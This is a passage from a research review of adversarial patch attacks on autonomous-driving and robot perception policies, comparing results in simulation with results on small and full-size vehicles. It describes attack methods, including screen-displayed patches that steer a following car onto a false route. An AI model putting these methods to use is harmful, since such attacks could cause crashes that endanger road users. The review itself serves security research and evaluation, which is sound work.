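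The distance at which the detector misses the sign matters more than how many frames it misses. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker never dropped it and the car braked in time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues also found a fault in how earlier attackers had used EoT. Those attackers had optimised over sign sizes drawn evenly from a range, but when a car approaches at steady speed, most camera frames show a small, distant sign. The share of frames in which the sign has width s is proportional to 1/s². The team re-optimised the patches with these proportions, using only distances at which the car could still stop. The strongest attack's average miss rate rose from 71% to 88%, and at 25 mph it caused violations in all ten runs, up from none.

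### How small errors build up

Errors build up when the machine's mistakes lead it to views it handles badly. Many driving policies learn by imitating a human driver. To train theirs, Stocco and colleagues drove 30 laps by hand in each setting and tried to keep the car near the centre line. They added shifted copies of the images, but training data collected this way still contains few examples of recovering from the edge of the track. An attack that leaves the car there, pointing outwards, may cause a failure after the patch has gone.

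Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, saw something similar in a simulator. They added an error to OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, to imitate a patch on that car's rear. OpenPilot followed too closely, and at about 2 m it could no longer detect the other car and accelerated into it. OpenPilot already had this weakness at short range, and the injected error only brought the car close enough to trigger it.

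Another system is more likely to correct the error if it has its own source of information. In the same simulations, automatic emergency braking prevented every accident from this attack when it had its own sensor, but only 19% of them when it relied on the same corrupted distance.

An attack's success also depends on the manoeuvre. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues painted black lines on roads in CARLA and searched for the most harmful positions and angles. They scored each pattern by the steering angle summed over all the frames in which it was visible, which favours sustained errors over a single large one. The patterns mostly failed to cause serious failures on straight roads and left turns, but on right turns the car often left the road or collided. A car on a bend has less room for error because it leaves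 its lane if it merely stops turning. After examining which image features had driven the network's output, the team concluded that it had responded to the lines partly as if they were a barrier common in left-turn scenes, and so steered sharply left.

### How far a small car drifts

The kinematic bicycle model, which Sato and colleagues also used, gives a rough idea of how long an attack has to last. It treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and assumes that the tyres don't slip. If a car at speed v, with distance L between its axles, steers wrongly by an angle δ for a time t on a straight road, then

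θ = v · t · tan δ / L

y = (L / tan δ) · (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the heading error in radians and y is the sideways drift. While θ is small, the drift is close to

y ≈ v² · t² · tan δ / (2L)

The small car that Stocco and colleagues tested had a top speed of 1.4 m/s, took 21 camera frames a second and could steer up to 25° either way. It followed the middle of a track 52 cm wide, so a drift of 26 cm would take it off the track. Suppose its axles are 0.17 m apart and a patch causes a constant steering error of 5°, a fifth of the maximum steering angle.

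| Time under attack | Frames | Distance travelled | Heading error | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 s | about 7 | 49 cm | 14° | 6 cm |
| 0.7 s | about 15 | 98 cm | 29° | 24 cm |

Doubling the time the patch is in view roughly quadruples the drift, because the heading error grows steadily during that time and the car moves sideways faster as the error grows.

The heading error also remains when the patch leaves view. If the wheels only returned to straight ahead, the car would keep moving sideways at v · sin θ. After the shorter attack, that speed is 35 cm/s, and the policy has more than half a second, or about 12 frames, to turn the car back before it leaves the track. After the longer attack, the speed is 68 cm/s, and the car leaves the track before the next frame arrives. Even an immediate correction at full lock would be too late, because the car would drift another 4 or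 5 cm while straightening. The same correction after the shorter attack would stop the drift at about 7 cm.

If the patch works over a fixed stretch of road of length d, the car's drift doesn't depend on its speed v, because t = d/v and the drift becomes d² · tan δ / (2L). At lower speeds, though, the policy gets more frames in which to respond.

The 5° must be the error left after any correction the policy makes while the patch is visible. Turning also changes the camera's view of the patch, which may end the attack early. The calculation gives an error large enough to cause a failure, but it doesn't establish whether a given patch can produce that error.

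### What simulators leave out

Aljalbout and colleagues' survey of the sim-to-real gap lists many mechanical and electrical effects that simulators simplify or omit. It doesn't discuss attacks, so we mostly have to infer whether each effect helps or hinders an attacker.

Delay between the image and the action usually helps the attacker. A car at 1.4 m/s covers 14 cm in a tenth of a second, so a policy with that much delay steers for a position 14 cm behind the car. When the patch leaves view, the first corrections are too weak because they respond to an earlier, smaller heading error. Delay could hinder an attack that relies on a precise sequence of views, since the car will no longer be where the optimiser expected. Stocco and colleagues suggest that delay in the car's mechanical response may be one reason the physical car drove a less smooth path than its digital twin.

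Motors also take time to reach the commanded angle or speed, while many simulators treat them as instant. This lag delays an attack's effect more than it reduces it. Suppose the small car's wheels close about 63% of the remaining gap to the commanded angle every 0.1 s. When the 0.35 s attack ends, the car has drifted less than 4 cm instead of 6 cm. But the wheels return just as slowly, so without a correction the car still ends up with a heading error of about 14°. A cap on how fast the steering may turn, like OpenPilot's, protects well against a large but brief error, because the wheels never reach the commanded angle, but it does little against a modest error that lasts.

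Play in the steering (slack in the gears and linkages) prevents very small commands from having any effect. This should hinder an attack that causes errors smaller than the slack. But it also blocks small corrections, so the car wanders more and may be closer to the edge of its lane when a stronger attack begins.

When friction is low, the tyres slip and the machine follows a wrong command less closely, which hinders the attack at first. But the machine also follows the correction less closely and needs more distance to brake, so low friction is more likely to help an attack that has already pushed the machine off course.

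As a battery drains, its voltage drops and the motors weaken, so the car goes more slowly at the same throttle setting. This gives the policy more frames per metre in which to recover, which slightly hinders the attacker. But a weak battery can also cause failures by itself. Stocco and colleagues recharged their battery, which had a maximum of 12.7 volts, whenever it fell below 11.8 because the car drove badly below that. Researchers who test an attack when the battery is low could easily blame the patch for failures the battery caused, unless they also run the unattacked policy at the same voltage.

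### Tests that change the dynamics and keep the attack fixed

A few experiments isolate parts of this, all in simulation. Wang, Luo and colleagues used detection rates measured from their own video of one earlier stop-sign patch and changed only the simulated car. At 35 mph, with a tracker that drops a sign after six missed frames, the car crossed the stop line in 20% of runs when it braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none when it braked at 6.0 m/s². With a tracker that drops a sign after five missed frames, the figures were 50% and 0%.

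The stopping distance, v²/(2a) for braking from speed v at a rate a, explains why: it is about 36 m with the gentler braking and 20 m with the harder. The patch hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 m, but in only 12% between 20 and 25 m. A car with the harder braking could therefore still stop in time after the patch had mostly stopped working. The team's re-optimised patch still caused violations in 90 to 100% of runs under all four settings, so better brakes protected the car only from the weaker attack. The results for the gentler braking don't include runs with a clean sign, which the detector might also have missed at 36 m.

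Chen and colleagues varied road friction in tests that altered OpenPilot's intended path by a fixed amount whenever the car crossed an imaginary patch on the road. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. Three safeguards combined (a simulated driver, limits on OpenPilot's commands, and emergency braking that used the corrupted data) prevented 47% of these accidents on a normal road, 44% with a quarter less friction, 46% with half less, and 18% with three-quarters less, a level meant to represent ice.

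This supports the idea that low friction hampers recovery, but only when the loss of friction is severe. It can't show whether ice also weakens the attack's initial push, because the accident rate without safeguards was already 100% on a dry road. Chen and colleagues also don't report runs on ice without an attack, so the ice alone may have caused some of the accidents.

They also varied the driver's reaction time, with no other safeguard switched on. A driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 78% of the accidents from the steering attack, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. Late correction helped the attack, though the delay was the driver's, not the delay between a policy's camera and its motors.

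Sato and colleagues tested whether unexpected motion would spoil an attack. They displaced the car at every control step from the path they had assumed when optimising the patch. With an average displacement of 1 m, the attack still succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios. Their patches were tens of metres long and optimised with random motion errors, so a small patch optimised without such errors could fail much more easily.

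### Does smoothing protect a robot arm?

Lu and colleagues did not test their suggestion that smoothing and mechanical redundancy partly protect a real arm. Their ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, cover the loss terms, the patch size and the phrases used to optimise the patch, but not how the arm carries out its commands. In their few trials on a real arm, the patch made every attempt fail, so those trials show no sign of such protection.

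Smoothing could help against some attacks. If a controller averages each command with the four before it, a patch that pushes the hand alternately 1 cm left and 1 cm right causes an averaged error of only 0.2 cm. If the patch pushes 1 cm left on every step, the averaged error is the full 1 cm from the fifth step on. Smoothing should therefore weaken erratic attacks but do little against a texture like Lee and colleagues', which draws the gripper steadily towards an object. Lu and colleagues did not optimise their patch to push the arm in a particular direction, so its errors may well be erratic, but they don't report how the errors vary from step to step.

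Mechanical redundancy is a weaker explanation. The term usually means that an arm has more joints than it needs to place its hand, which gives it several ways to reach a commanded position. But a model such as OpenVLA commands the movement of the hand itself, so if that command is wrong, the extra joints do not correct it.

A direct test would keep the policy, the patch and the arm the same and switch the smoothing on and off. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or one that varies delay or friction on a physical machine while keeping the visual attack the same.

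## Reading the trials on small robot cars

Small robot cars are cheap and can crash without hurting anyone, so researchers can repeat an attack dozens of times in one room. Stocco and colleagues put the cost of the car and track for their study at about $500. The tests involve a real camera, motors and delays, but the cars usually drive at walking pace on short courses with no traffic.

### One car and its digital twin

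Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, an open-source radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale. They built its digital twin in the game engine Unity, using a high-resolution picture of the real track. The track is 11 m long and has three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. They gave the simulated camera the same field of view, frame rate and height as the physical one.

The team tested three designs of steering network. DAVE-2 and Epoch calculate the steering angle from the current image, while Chauffeur also uses features from the previous 100 images. The team trained each design once for each world, which made six networks. Each network drove 50 laps in its own world without leaving the track, so the benign failure rate was close to zero in both worlds.

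The attack was a universal perturbation, a faint pattern applied identically to every frame. To make each pattern, the team looked for the smallest change that would flip the predicted steering from left to right or right to left. They applied it at its original strength and at double strength, either throughout the lap or only near one of the four bends. Each network had 12 one-lap runs, for a total of 72.

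The car left the track in 32 of the 36 simulated runs and 22 of the 36 physical runs. The last three columns of the table compare the severity of each simulated run with that of its physical counterpart. The score is 0 for a clean lap, 2 to 6 if the car leaves the track but recovers, and 11 to 15 if it does not recover. Earlier failures score higher.

| Network | Failures in simulation (of 12) | Failures on the car (of 12) | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the car |
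|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Epoch | 12 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 0 |

A split of 16 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the scale left the physical car little room to do worse. DAVE-2 had the maximum severity of 15 in every simulated run, so its physical runs could only match or improve on that. Epoch's simulated runs averaged about 14. Only Chauffeur had much room to do worse, and it completed every lap on the physical car.

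DAVE-2's scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 15 means that the car left the track for good in the first of five sectors. Yet in 8 of the 12 runs the attack was active only near one bend, and the four bends can't all be in the first sector. Perhaps the team counted sectors from where the attack began, but the paper doesn't explain this.

Leaving severity aside, the simulated and real trials agreed on whether the car failed in 26 of the 36 pairs. They agreed in 22 of 24 pairs for DAVE-2 and Epoch, but in only 4 of 12 for Chauffeur. Testing a single model could therefore have made simulation look like a perfect predictor of failure (DAVE-2) or a nearly useless one (Chauffeur).

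Stocco and colleagues write that simulated attacks overestimate the number of failures, and that these failures do not correlate with physical ones. This is difficult to reconcile with their other conclusion, that researchers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation alone. Their results fit a narrower claim, that a network which withstands the attack in simulation will probably withstand it on the car. The evidence for even this claim is only four simulated passes, all by Chauffeur.

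The team thinks the attack was weaker on the car because real images are noisier and more varied, while clean simulated images have more predictable pixel values that are easier to exploit. This may be right, but two networks of the same design can differ in robustness even if they learn from the same data, and the team had only one network of each design for simulation and one for the car. Chauffeur's 8 failures in simulation and none on the car may partly reflect chance differences between its two trained networks.

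The patterns may also have differed in strength. The method searches for the smallest change that works on the training images, and the paper doesn't give the size of each pattern. When the team added ordinary noise to the physical Chauffeur's images, the car failed in 12 of 20 laps, so altered images could disrupt its steering. The adversarial pattern may have been too faint. A random pattern of the same strength would have been a useful control.

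Printing and lighting could not have weakened the attack either, because the software added the pattern to each frame after the camera had recorded it. The team also never transferred a pattern between simulation and the real world.

### Ordinary image damage went the other way

Stocco and colleagues also ran 570 laps with 19 kinds of ordinary image damage, or corruptions, each at five strengths. Software added these to the frames too, so the fog was an image effect, not real fog. The totals below combine the three networks.

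| Corruption | Runs in each world | Failures, simulation | Failures, car | Left for good, simulation | Left for good, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 | 152 | 191 |

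The overall failure rates were close, at 69% in simulation and 72% on the car. The physical car failed more often under blur and under changes to brightness, contrast and colour, but slightly less often under the other three kinds of damage. This may be because a physical camera's images already contain some blur and uneven light, which the added damage makes worse.

The bigger difference was in recovery. The simulated car got back onto the track after 45 of its 197 failures, and the physical car after only 15 of its 206. This fits with the physical car's delayed steering and less smooth path, which make a drift harder to correct. If the physical car was generally worse at recovering, easier handling is unlikely to explain why it survived more of the attacks. The cause is more likely to be the images, the networks or the patterns.

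Passing a test in simulation was only moderate evidence of passing it on the car. The team lists 86 test configurations in which the simulated car completed its lap, and the physical car failed in 25 of them. The network's uncertainty helped predict which ones. The team measured it by running the network repeatedly on the same image with random parts switched off and recording how much the steering angle varied. If they had run physical tests only for configurations with above-median uncertainty in simulation, they would have skipped 44 of the 86 tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. They report the 4 missed failures as 5% of all 86 configurations, but they are 16% of the failures.

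### A texture optimised in a copy of the room

In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) moved an attack from simulation to a real car. Their simulator was a neural radiance field (NeRF), a model that learns a scene from photographs and can render it from new viewpoints. The NeRF stores a colour and a density for each point in space, and computes each pixel by combining the colours along a line of sight. This calculation is differentiable, so the optimiser can get the gradients that a game engine doesn't provide.

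The team recorded 2,161 images of a room with a phone, some of them with the phone mounted on the car. In the resulting NeRF they placed a virtual cube at one corner of a square track and optimised its colours θ to push the car as far as possible from its path over the whole drive:

θ* = argmax over θ of Σ CTE(x_t)

o_t = h(x_t, θ),  u_t = π(o_t),  x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

Here x_t is the car's position and heading at step t, and CTE, the cross-track error, is its distance from the intended path. The renderer h produces the camera image o_t, the policy π turns the image into a steering command u_t, and the motion model f calculates where the car goes next. The sum covers every step, which again favours sustained errors. The gradient calculation ignores how a small change in the car's position would alter the next image, because including this made the loss too irregular to be useful.

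The physical car was a RACECAR/J, which took 10 images a second and drove at a fixed speed under the control of a separate computer. As far as the paper describes, the same policy drove in the NeRF and in the room, which removes a confounder that affected the Donkey Car study. The policy had learned from 9,584 real images and 12,000 NeRF images to imitate a controller that had access to the car's exact position.

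A patterned three-dimensional object is hard to make, so Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues used only a flat square and tested it in two ways. In the green-screen test, software pasted the texture into each camera frame, using positions from a motion-capture system to get the perspective right. In the monitor test, a 27-inch screen at the corner displayed the texture, which could have been at most about 34 cm across. The team made five attacks of each kind, each starting from a different random texture. The table gives the total cross-track error and its standard deviation across these attacks. The paper gives no unit for the error.

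| Where the car drove | No attack | Random texture | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF copy of the room | – | 34 ± 4 | 157 ± 1 |
| Real room, texture pasted into the camera feed | 48 | 46 ± 3 | 248 ± 72 |
| Real room, texture on a monitor | 48 | 47 ± 3 | 76 ± 48 |

Compared with a random texture, the optimised one added 123 to the error in the NeRF, 202 when pasted into the real camera feed and 29 when shown on the monitor. Real driving therefore didn't weaken the attack when the texture was pasted into the feed, but most of the effect disappeared when the camera filmed it on a screen. The team suspects that the monitor changed the texture's appearance.

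The monitor result is still one of the clearer cases of artefact transfer on a small car. The test ran in a closed loop and included runs with no attack and with a random texture. No random texture made the car leave the track, but the optimised textures on the monitor sometimes did, though the paper doesn't report how often. With an average of 76 and a standard deviation of 48, some of the textures probably had almost no effect while others had a large one. The total also depends on how far the car strays after leaving the track, so it is a poor substitute for a count of failures.

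According to the paper, this kind of transfer requires the learned copy to be "sufficiently close to the deployment scene". A further experiment, which used CARLA in place of the real room, gives some idea of how much a copy's imperfections can matter. The team built a NeRF of a CARLA intersection, optimised the colours and positions of two cars and three fire hydrants in it, and put the results back into CARLA. The extra error, relative to a random attack, fell to between 31% and 42% of its value in the NeRF. No printer, screen or physical camera was involved, so the loss came from differences between the copy and the original. The team didn't compare better and worse copies of one scene, so we can't tell how close a copy needs to be.

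The objects' colours may be harder to transfer than their positions. In another CARLA experiment, Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues searched harder for harmful object positions, attacking a policy that had extra training against the earlier attacks. On the right turn, the total error was 2,682 in the NeRF and 2,707 in CARLA, compared with 1,648 without an attack. But the same method had no harmful effect in CARLA on the straight route, so the evidence that positions transfer better is weak.

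The physical attack also depended heavily on where the car started. Some textures worked only from particular positions, so the team optimised over several random starting points near the expected one. An attacker would need the policy's weights, a detailed set of photographs of the place and a good idea of the route. The result is evidence that attacks made in a copy of a known room can transfer, but it is weaker evidence for attacks made in a general-purpose simulator and used on an unfamiliar street.

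### A patch on another car's screen

Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, addressed the change in colour between screen and camera. They mounted a seven-inch screen on the side of one robot car and used it to attack another at an intersection. They wanted the second car's detector to report a go-straight, turn or pedestrian sign as a stop sign, so that the car would stop and let the attacker pass first. The screen was some distance from the sign, so the patch it displayed had to change how the detector classified a different part of the picture.

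The team displayed a varied set of patch-like images on the screen, photographed them, and trained a small network, SIT-Net, to predict the photograph from the original image. During optimisation, they passed each patch through SIT-Net, overlaid the result on recorded camera frames and ran the detector. The optimiser rewarded a confident stop-sign detection that overlapped the real sign, because a car might check the sign's position with its laser scanner.

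Without SIT-Net, the patches worked when overlaid on recorded frames but never worked on the real screen. With it, they worked in a substantial minority of frames. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector detected a stop sign with confidence above 0.5, based on about 1,000 frames per sign.

| Real sign | Screen, patch chosen by distance | Screen, one patch | Printed patch | No patch |
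|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9 | 30.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Turn | 27.4 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 18.0 | 15.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the first of these columns, the screen switched between three patches that the team had optimised for near, middle and far positions. Switching helped, but much less than SIT-Net did. The printed patches did badly, but the team had optimised them with an added penalty for unprintable colours, so being on paper may not be the only reason.

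Chahe and colleagues simulated their attack by pasting a patch into real camera frames, not by using a driving simulator. The fall to zero is still a warning about simulated results, because the background, camera and detector were already right, and an error in the patch's colour and contrast was enough to make the attack fail completely. A failed physical test may therefore mean only that the attacker neglected one step. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues did not model their monitor's colours, and a correction like SIT-Net might have recovered some of the effect they lost.

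SIT-Net was trained on photographs of the screen used to display the attack, so a real attacker would need to know roughly how the victim's camera reproduces colours. The attack was also white-box.

Chahe and colleagues present the attack as one on the car's decisions and show sequences from trials with moving cars, but they calculate success rates from frames rather than stops. A rate of 40% could mean that the car detected a stop sign steadily for several seconds or that the detection flickered on and off, so the table doesn't show how often the patch changed the car's behaviour.

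### A lead car that tries to steer the one behind it

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put the screen on the back of a lead car and tried to divert the following car to a different destination. Their system, JackZebra, uses five patches, each designed to make the following car steer in a particular direction: 18 or 6 degrees left, straight ahead, or 6 or 18 degrees right. A rear-facing camera tracks the following car, and JackZebra switches patches when that car strays from the attacker's route. The attacker can therefore correct errors during the drive, which isn't possible with a patch fixed to a wall or road.

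They repeatedly search for changes to the background and other inputs, such as navigation signals, that weaken the current patch, then improve the patch under those changes, instead of averaging over random conditions.

The JackZebra tests in CARLA used 13 ordinary routes and three false routes for each, with one, two and three intersections. A run counted as a hijack if the victim came within about 6 m of the false destination before a time limit. The attack succeeded on 34 of the 39 false routes against SimLingo, a VLA model for driving, and on 34 of 39 against TCP, a smaller network that plans a path. It succeeded less often on longer routes. Across the two victims, it hijacked 25 of 26 runs with one intersection and 20 of 26 with three.

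These rates are high, but the main results don't include runs in which the lead car displayed a blank screen or an unoptimised pattern. Such control runs matter more here than for a patch on a billboard, because the lead car itself drives along the false route, and a policy that tends to follow the car in front might take some of the wrong turns whatever the screen shows.

The team also varied the weather and light on one route, and the victim followed all of it in 11 of 14 conditions. The exceptions were two conditions with heavy rain, which blurred the patch, and one in which low sun reflected off the back of the lead car and changed the patch's colours. Renderers often handle reflections poorly, so even the simulated results are a reason for caution about real streets.

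Sun and colleagues ran the physical test indoors with two small cars. The victim, a Donkey Car, sent its camera images over WiFi to a server running TCP, and the lead car carried a phone as its screen. They programmed the victim to go straight, then displayed patches on the phone in a preset order. The table gives the victim's average steering angle during each phase, with negative values for left.

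| Room | Patch on the phone | Duration | Average steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | – | +1.4° |
| First | Left | 5.6 s | −20.5° |
| First | Straight | 3.4 s | −5.3° |
| First | Right | 7.9 s | +13.1° |
| Second | None | – | +0.3° |
| Second | Right | 3.4 s | +10.0° |
| Second | Straight | 8.3 s | +0.2° |

The steering clearly changed a lot with the patch. In the previous section's drift calculation, a 5° error lasting 0.7 seconds was enough to run a small car off its track. The left patch caused an error about four times as large for eight times as long.

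The paper also reports 100% "hijacking compliance" in both rooms, but the term means something different here than in the CARLA simulations. In CARLA, it is the share of the false route that the victim covers. In the physical test, it means that the victim completed the planned sequence of patches, with no intended or false destination involved. Because the team fixed the order of the patches, the test also left out the rear-camera feedback that is meant to keep JackZebra's victim on the false route. The trial is evidence that a physical car steers in response to the patches, but the 34 of 39 result comes only from simulation.

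A second measure, steering compliance, is defined as the share of patch changes after which the steering moves in the intended direction. It was 83.3% in the first room and 100% in the second. But the first room's three phases have rates of 75%, 80% and 90.9%, and a single patch change can only score 0 or 100%. The physical figures must therefore be based on something else, perhaps short stretches of frames, so they can't be compared with the rates of 73% and 78% from CARLA.

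The link between the two tests is also unclear. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the phone displayed the patches they had used in CARLA or new ones, so the trial may not test whether the same patches transfer. They also don't describe retraining TCP for indoor floors. If the policy had learned only from simulated streets, almost any bright pattern might have disturbed its steering in an unfamiliar room. The car steered in the direction each patch was meant to push it, which counts against that explanation, since a pattern that merely confused the policy would be unlikely to do this each time. But the paper gives figures for only one sequence in each room, and none for a random pattern.

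### Attacks computed on board, and policies that learn by trial and error

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested several attacks on two small physical cars, a JetRacer and a Yahboom ROSMaster X3. A neural network on each car picks a point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers towards it. The study reveals a source of error in physical trials, but it can't show whether simulated attacks transfer because it used no simulator.

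Two of their attacks compute a new perturbation for each camera frame while the car is driving. FGSM takes a single gradient step and adds little delay, while PGD takes many steps, which greatly lengthens the processing time and lowers the frame rate. The team estimates that steering becomes unstable if the delay between camera and motors exceeds a tenth of a second. So when the car swerves under PGD, the perturbation, the delay, or both may be responsible. A control would run the same calculations and then discard the result. The Donkey Car study largely avoided the problem because Stocco and colleagues computed each perturbation beforehand and only had to add it to the frame.

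Nguyen and colleagues also projected false lane lines onto the floor. The car steered well away from its normal path, and its processing speed hardly changed. This attack goes through the physical camera, but it imitates ordinary lane markings and doesn't need an optimised pattern, so we can infer little from its success about whether adversarial textures from a simulator would work.

The policies in the Donkey Car and NeRF studies learned by imitating a human driver or a controller. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, with a reward for driving well. Stocco and colleagues decided against using AWS DeepRacer, a small car designed mostly for this kind of training, partly because it would have tied them to Amazon's technology. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) studies a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its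 attack uses a patterned object fixed to the ground and accounts for how the object's position relative to the car changes as the policy drives. The attacker has white-box access because the aim is to establish whether such a weakness exists.

Results from policies trained by imitation may not carry over to these policies, which learn by trial and error. Such a policy makes many mistakes during training, so it has probably practised returning from the edge of the track and may recover better from a brief attack. But Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues trained their policy on examples of recovery from various distances off the path, and their textures still sometimes made the real car leave the track.

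Reinforcement learning could also allow a cleaner test of transfer. Trial and error is slow and hard on the hardware, so researchers often train such a policy in a simulator and then load it onto the physical car. They could then test an attack on the same weights in the simulator and on the car, without having to train the policy on images from both.

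## Reading the tests on full-size vehicles

Very little of the evidence on adversarial attacks comes from full-size vehicles. A test needs a car that software can drive, an empty road and a way for the attack to succeed without hurting anyone. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on attacking and defending the AI in self-driving cars, puts the price of a research vehicle at about $250,000. Of the 63 works in the survey, 47 evaluated only one component, such as an object detector. The other 16 tested a whole driving system, and the survey lists just three that used a real vehicle.

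Another obstacle is that most production systems are closed, so researchers can't compute gradients through them or see why an attack failed. When Sato and colleagues studied automated lane centring in 2020, OpenPilot was the only production system they knew of with public code.

Several attack papers from 2026 did not test on a full-size car. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studies how a car reacts to pedestrians in patterned T-shirts, and uses the CARLA simulator because a physical test would be expensive and could endanger the pedestrians. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, put patches on trucks in CARLA and also printed them, but tested only object detectors. They describe high physical success rates but give no figures. The "physical" patch in *Off the Rails* (2026) appears in NAVSIM, a benchmark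 built from recorded drives. It succeeded against all four driving planners on one recording, but over the wider set it lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%.

### One attack, tested in four pieces

Sato and colleagues used a full-size car for only part of their attack on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay ready to take over. The attack is a long sheet on the road that looks like a repair with pale dirt on it. It makes OpenPilot's lane-detection network output lane lines that bend to one side, and the car follows them.

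The first test, described earlier, used real road footage from recorded drives, with no printed patch and no moving car. With patches 24 to 36 m long, the simulated car left its lane in at least 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average.

For the second test, they printed a road and a patch on paper at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at them from a tripod. At full size, the patch would be 12 m long. OpenPilot commanded 24.5° of steering to the left, close to the 23.4° expected from the optimisation. Without the patch, it commanded 0.9° to the right. With the patch, the command stayed between 20° and 25° left in 12 lighting conditions, and between 23° and 26° left from 45 camera positions.

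This is good evidence that the pattern still works after being printed and viewed through a camera, at least in modest light. The brightest test condition was 1,210 lux, typical of an overcast day, and bright sunlight is about 90 times stronger. The camera was also stationary. OpenPilot's network carries information from one frame to the next, so an unchanging view may have let it settle on a false reading that a moving car would disrupt.

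The car was moving again in the third test, the simulated drives over a 70 m patch mentioned earlier. These drives used a simulator called LGSVL. In one scenario, the car drove at 65 mph on a highway with a concrete barrier to the left of its lane. In the other, it drove at 45 mph on a local road while a truck approached in the opposite lane. The car hit the barrier or the truck in every attacked run, and without the attack it strayed less than 2 cm on average. The simulation left out emergency braking and other driver aids.

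To test whether those aids would help, the team installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at 28 mph past cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. The software replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence recorded in the simulator at the same speed, so there was no patch on the road. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

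The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane detection. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never engaged. Sato and colleagues think Toyota set the brakes to act only when a crash is almost certain. Cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so brakes that use radar might respond differently to a real truck.

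| Test | Patch | What the camera recorded | Lane detector | Car's motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | 24–36 m, digital | Real road, patch added later | Active | Calculated |
| Miniature road | Equivalent to 12 m, printed | Printed road and patch | Active | None |
| LGSVL | 70 m, rendered | Simulated road and patch | Active | Simulated |
| Toyota Camry | None | Real road without a patch | Output replaced | Real |

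In these tests, no moving car filmed a printed patch and steered in response. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this. They had no private test track, and OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph.

The four successes together do not test the whole attack. The patch changed size between tests, and in the recorded drives a 12 m patch, the length that the miniature represented, succeeded in only 66% of scenarios. The Camry result applies to a real attack only if a patch would mislead the lane detector on a real road for as long as it did in the simulator, which is the point most in need of testing. The detector had no chance to recover in the Camry trial because the car followed the replayed sequence regardless of what its camera saw. The trial is therefore evidence only about what happens after a patch has made the lane detector fail.

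In an earlier road test by the company Tencent, as Sato and colleagues describe it, white stickers made Tesla's Autopilot follow false lane lines where the road had no real ones. The stickers imitated ordinary markings, so the test provides little evidence about optimised patterns. When Sato and colleagues digitally added false lines to roads with real markings, the best ones succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios at a length of 12 m and 54% at 36 m.

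### Simulated traffic scenarios on a real track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took scenarios from the LGSVL simulator to a test track, using the same driving software in both. The scenarios were ordinary traffic situations with no adversarial patch or texture. In one, a self-driving Lincoln turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The team built a digital twin of the track and simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m, which happened in about 2% of the simulations.

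The researchers chose seven versions and repeated them on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform. Setup took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half-day.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

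On the track, 62.5% of the runs based on unsafe simulations were unsafe, including one collision, and 93.3% of those based on safe simulations were safe. These are percentages of runs, although the paper's introduction calls them percentages of "test cases". The 62.5% comes from only two versions of the scene. If the simulator had no predictive value, a split this uneven would occur about one time in a hundred.

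The simulator was much better at identifying risky scenarios than at predicting a particular run. In one version, the closest approach was 4.78 m in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 m on the track. Some of that spread arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand. But even five identical simulations gave somewhat different paths, so the driving software or its link to the simulator was also inconsistent.

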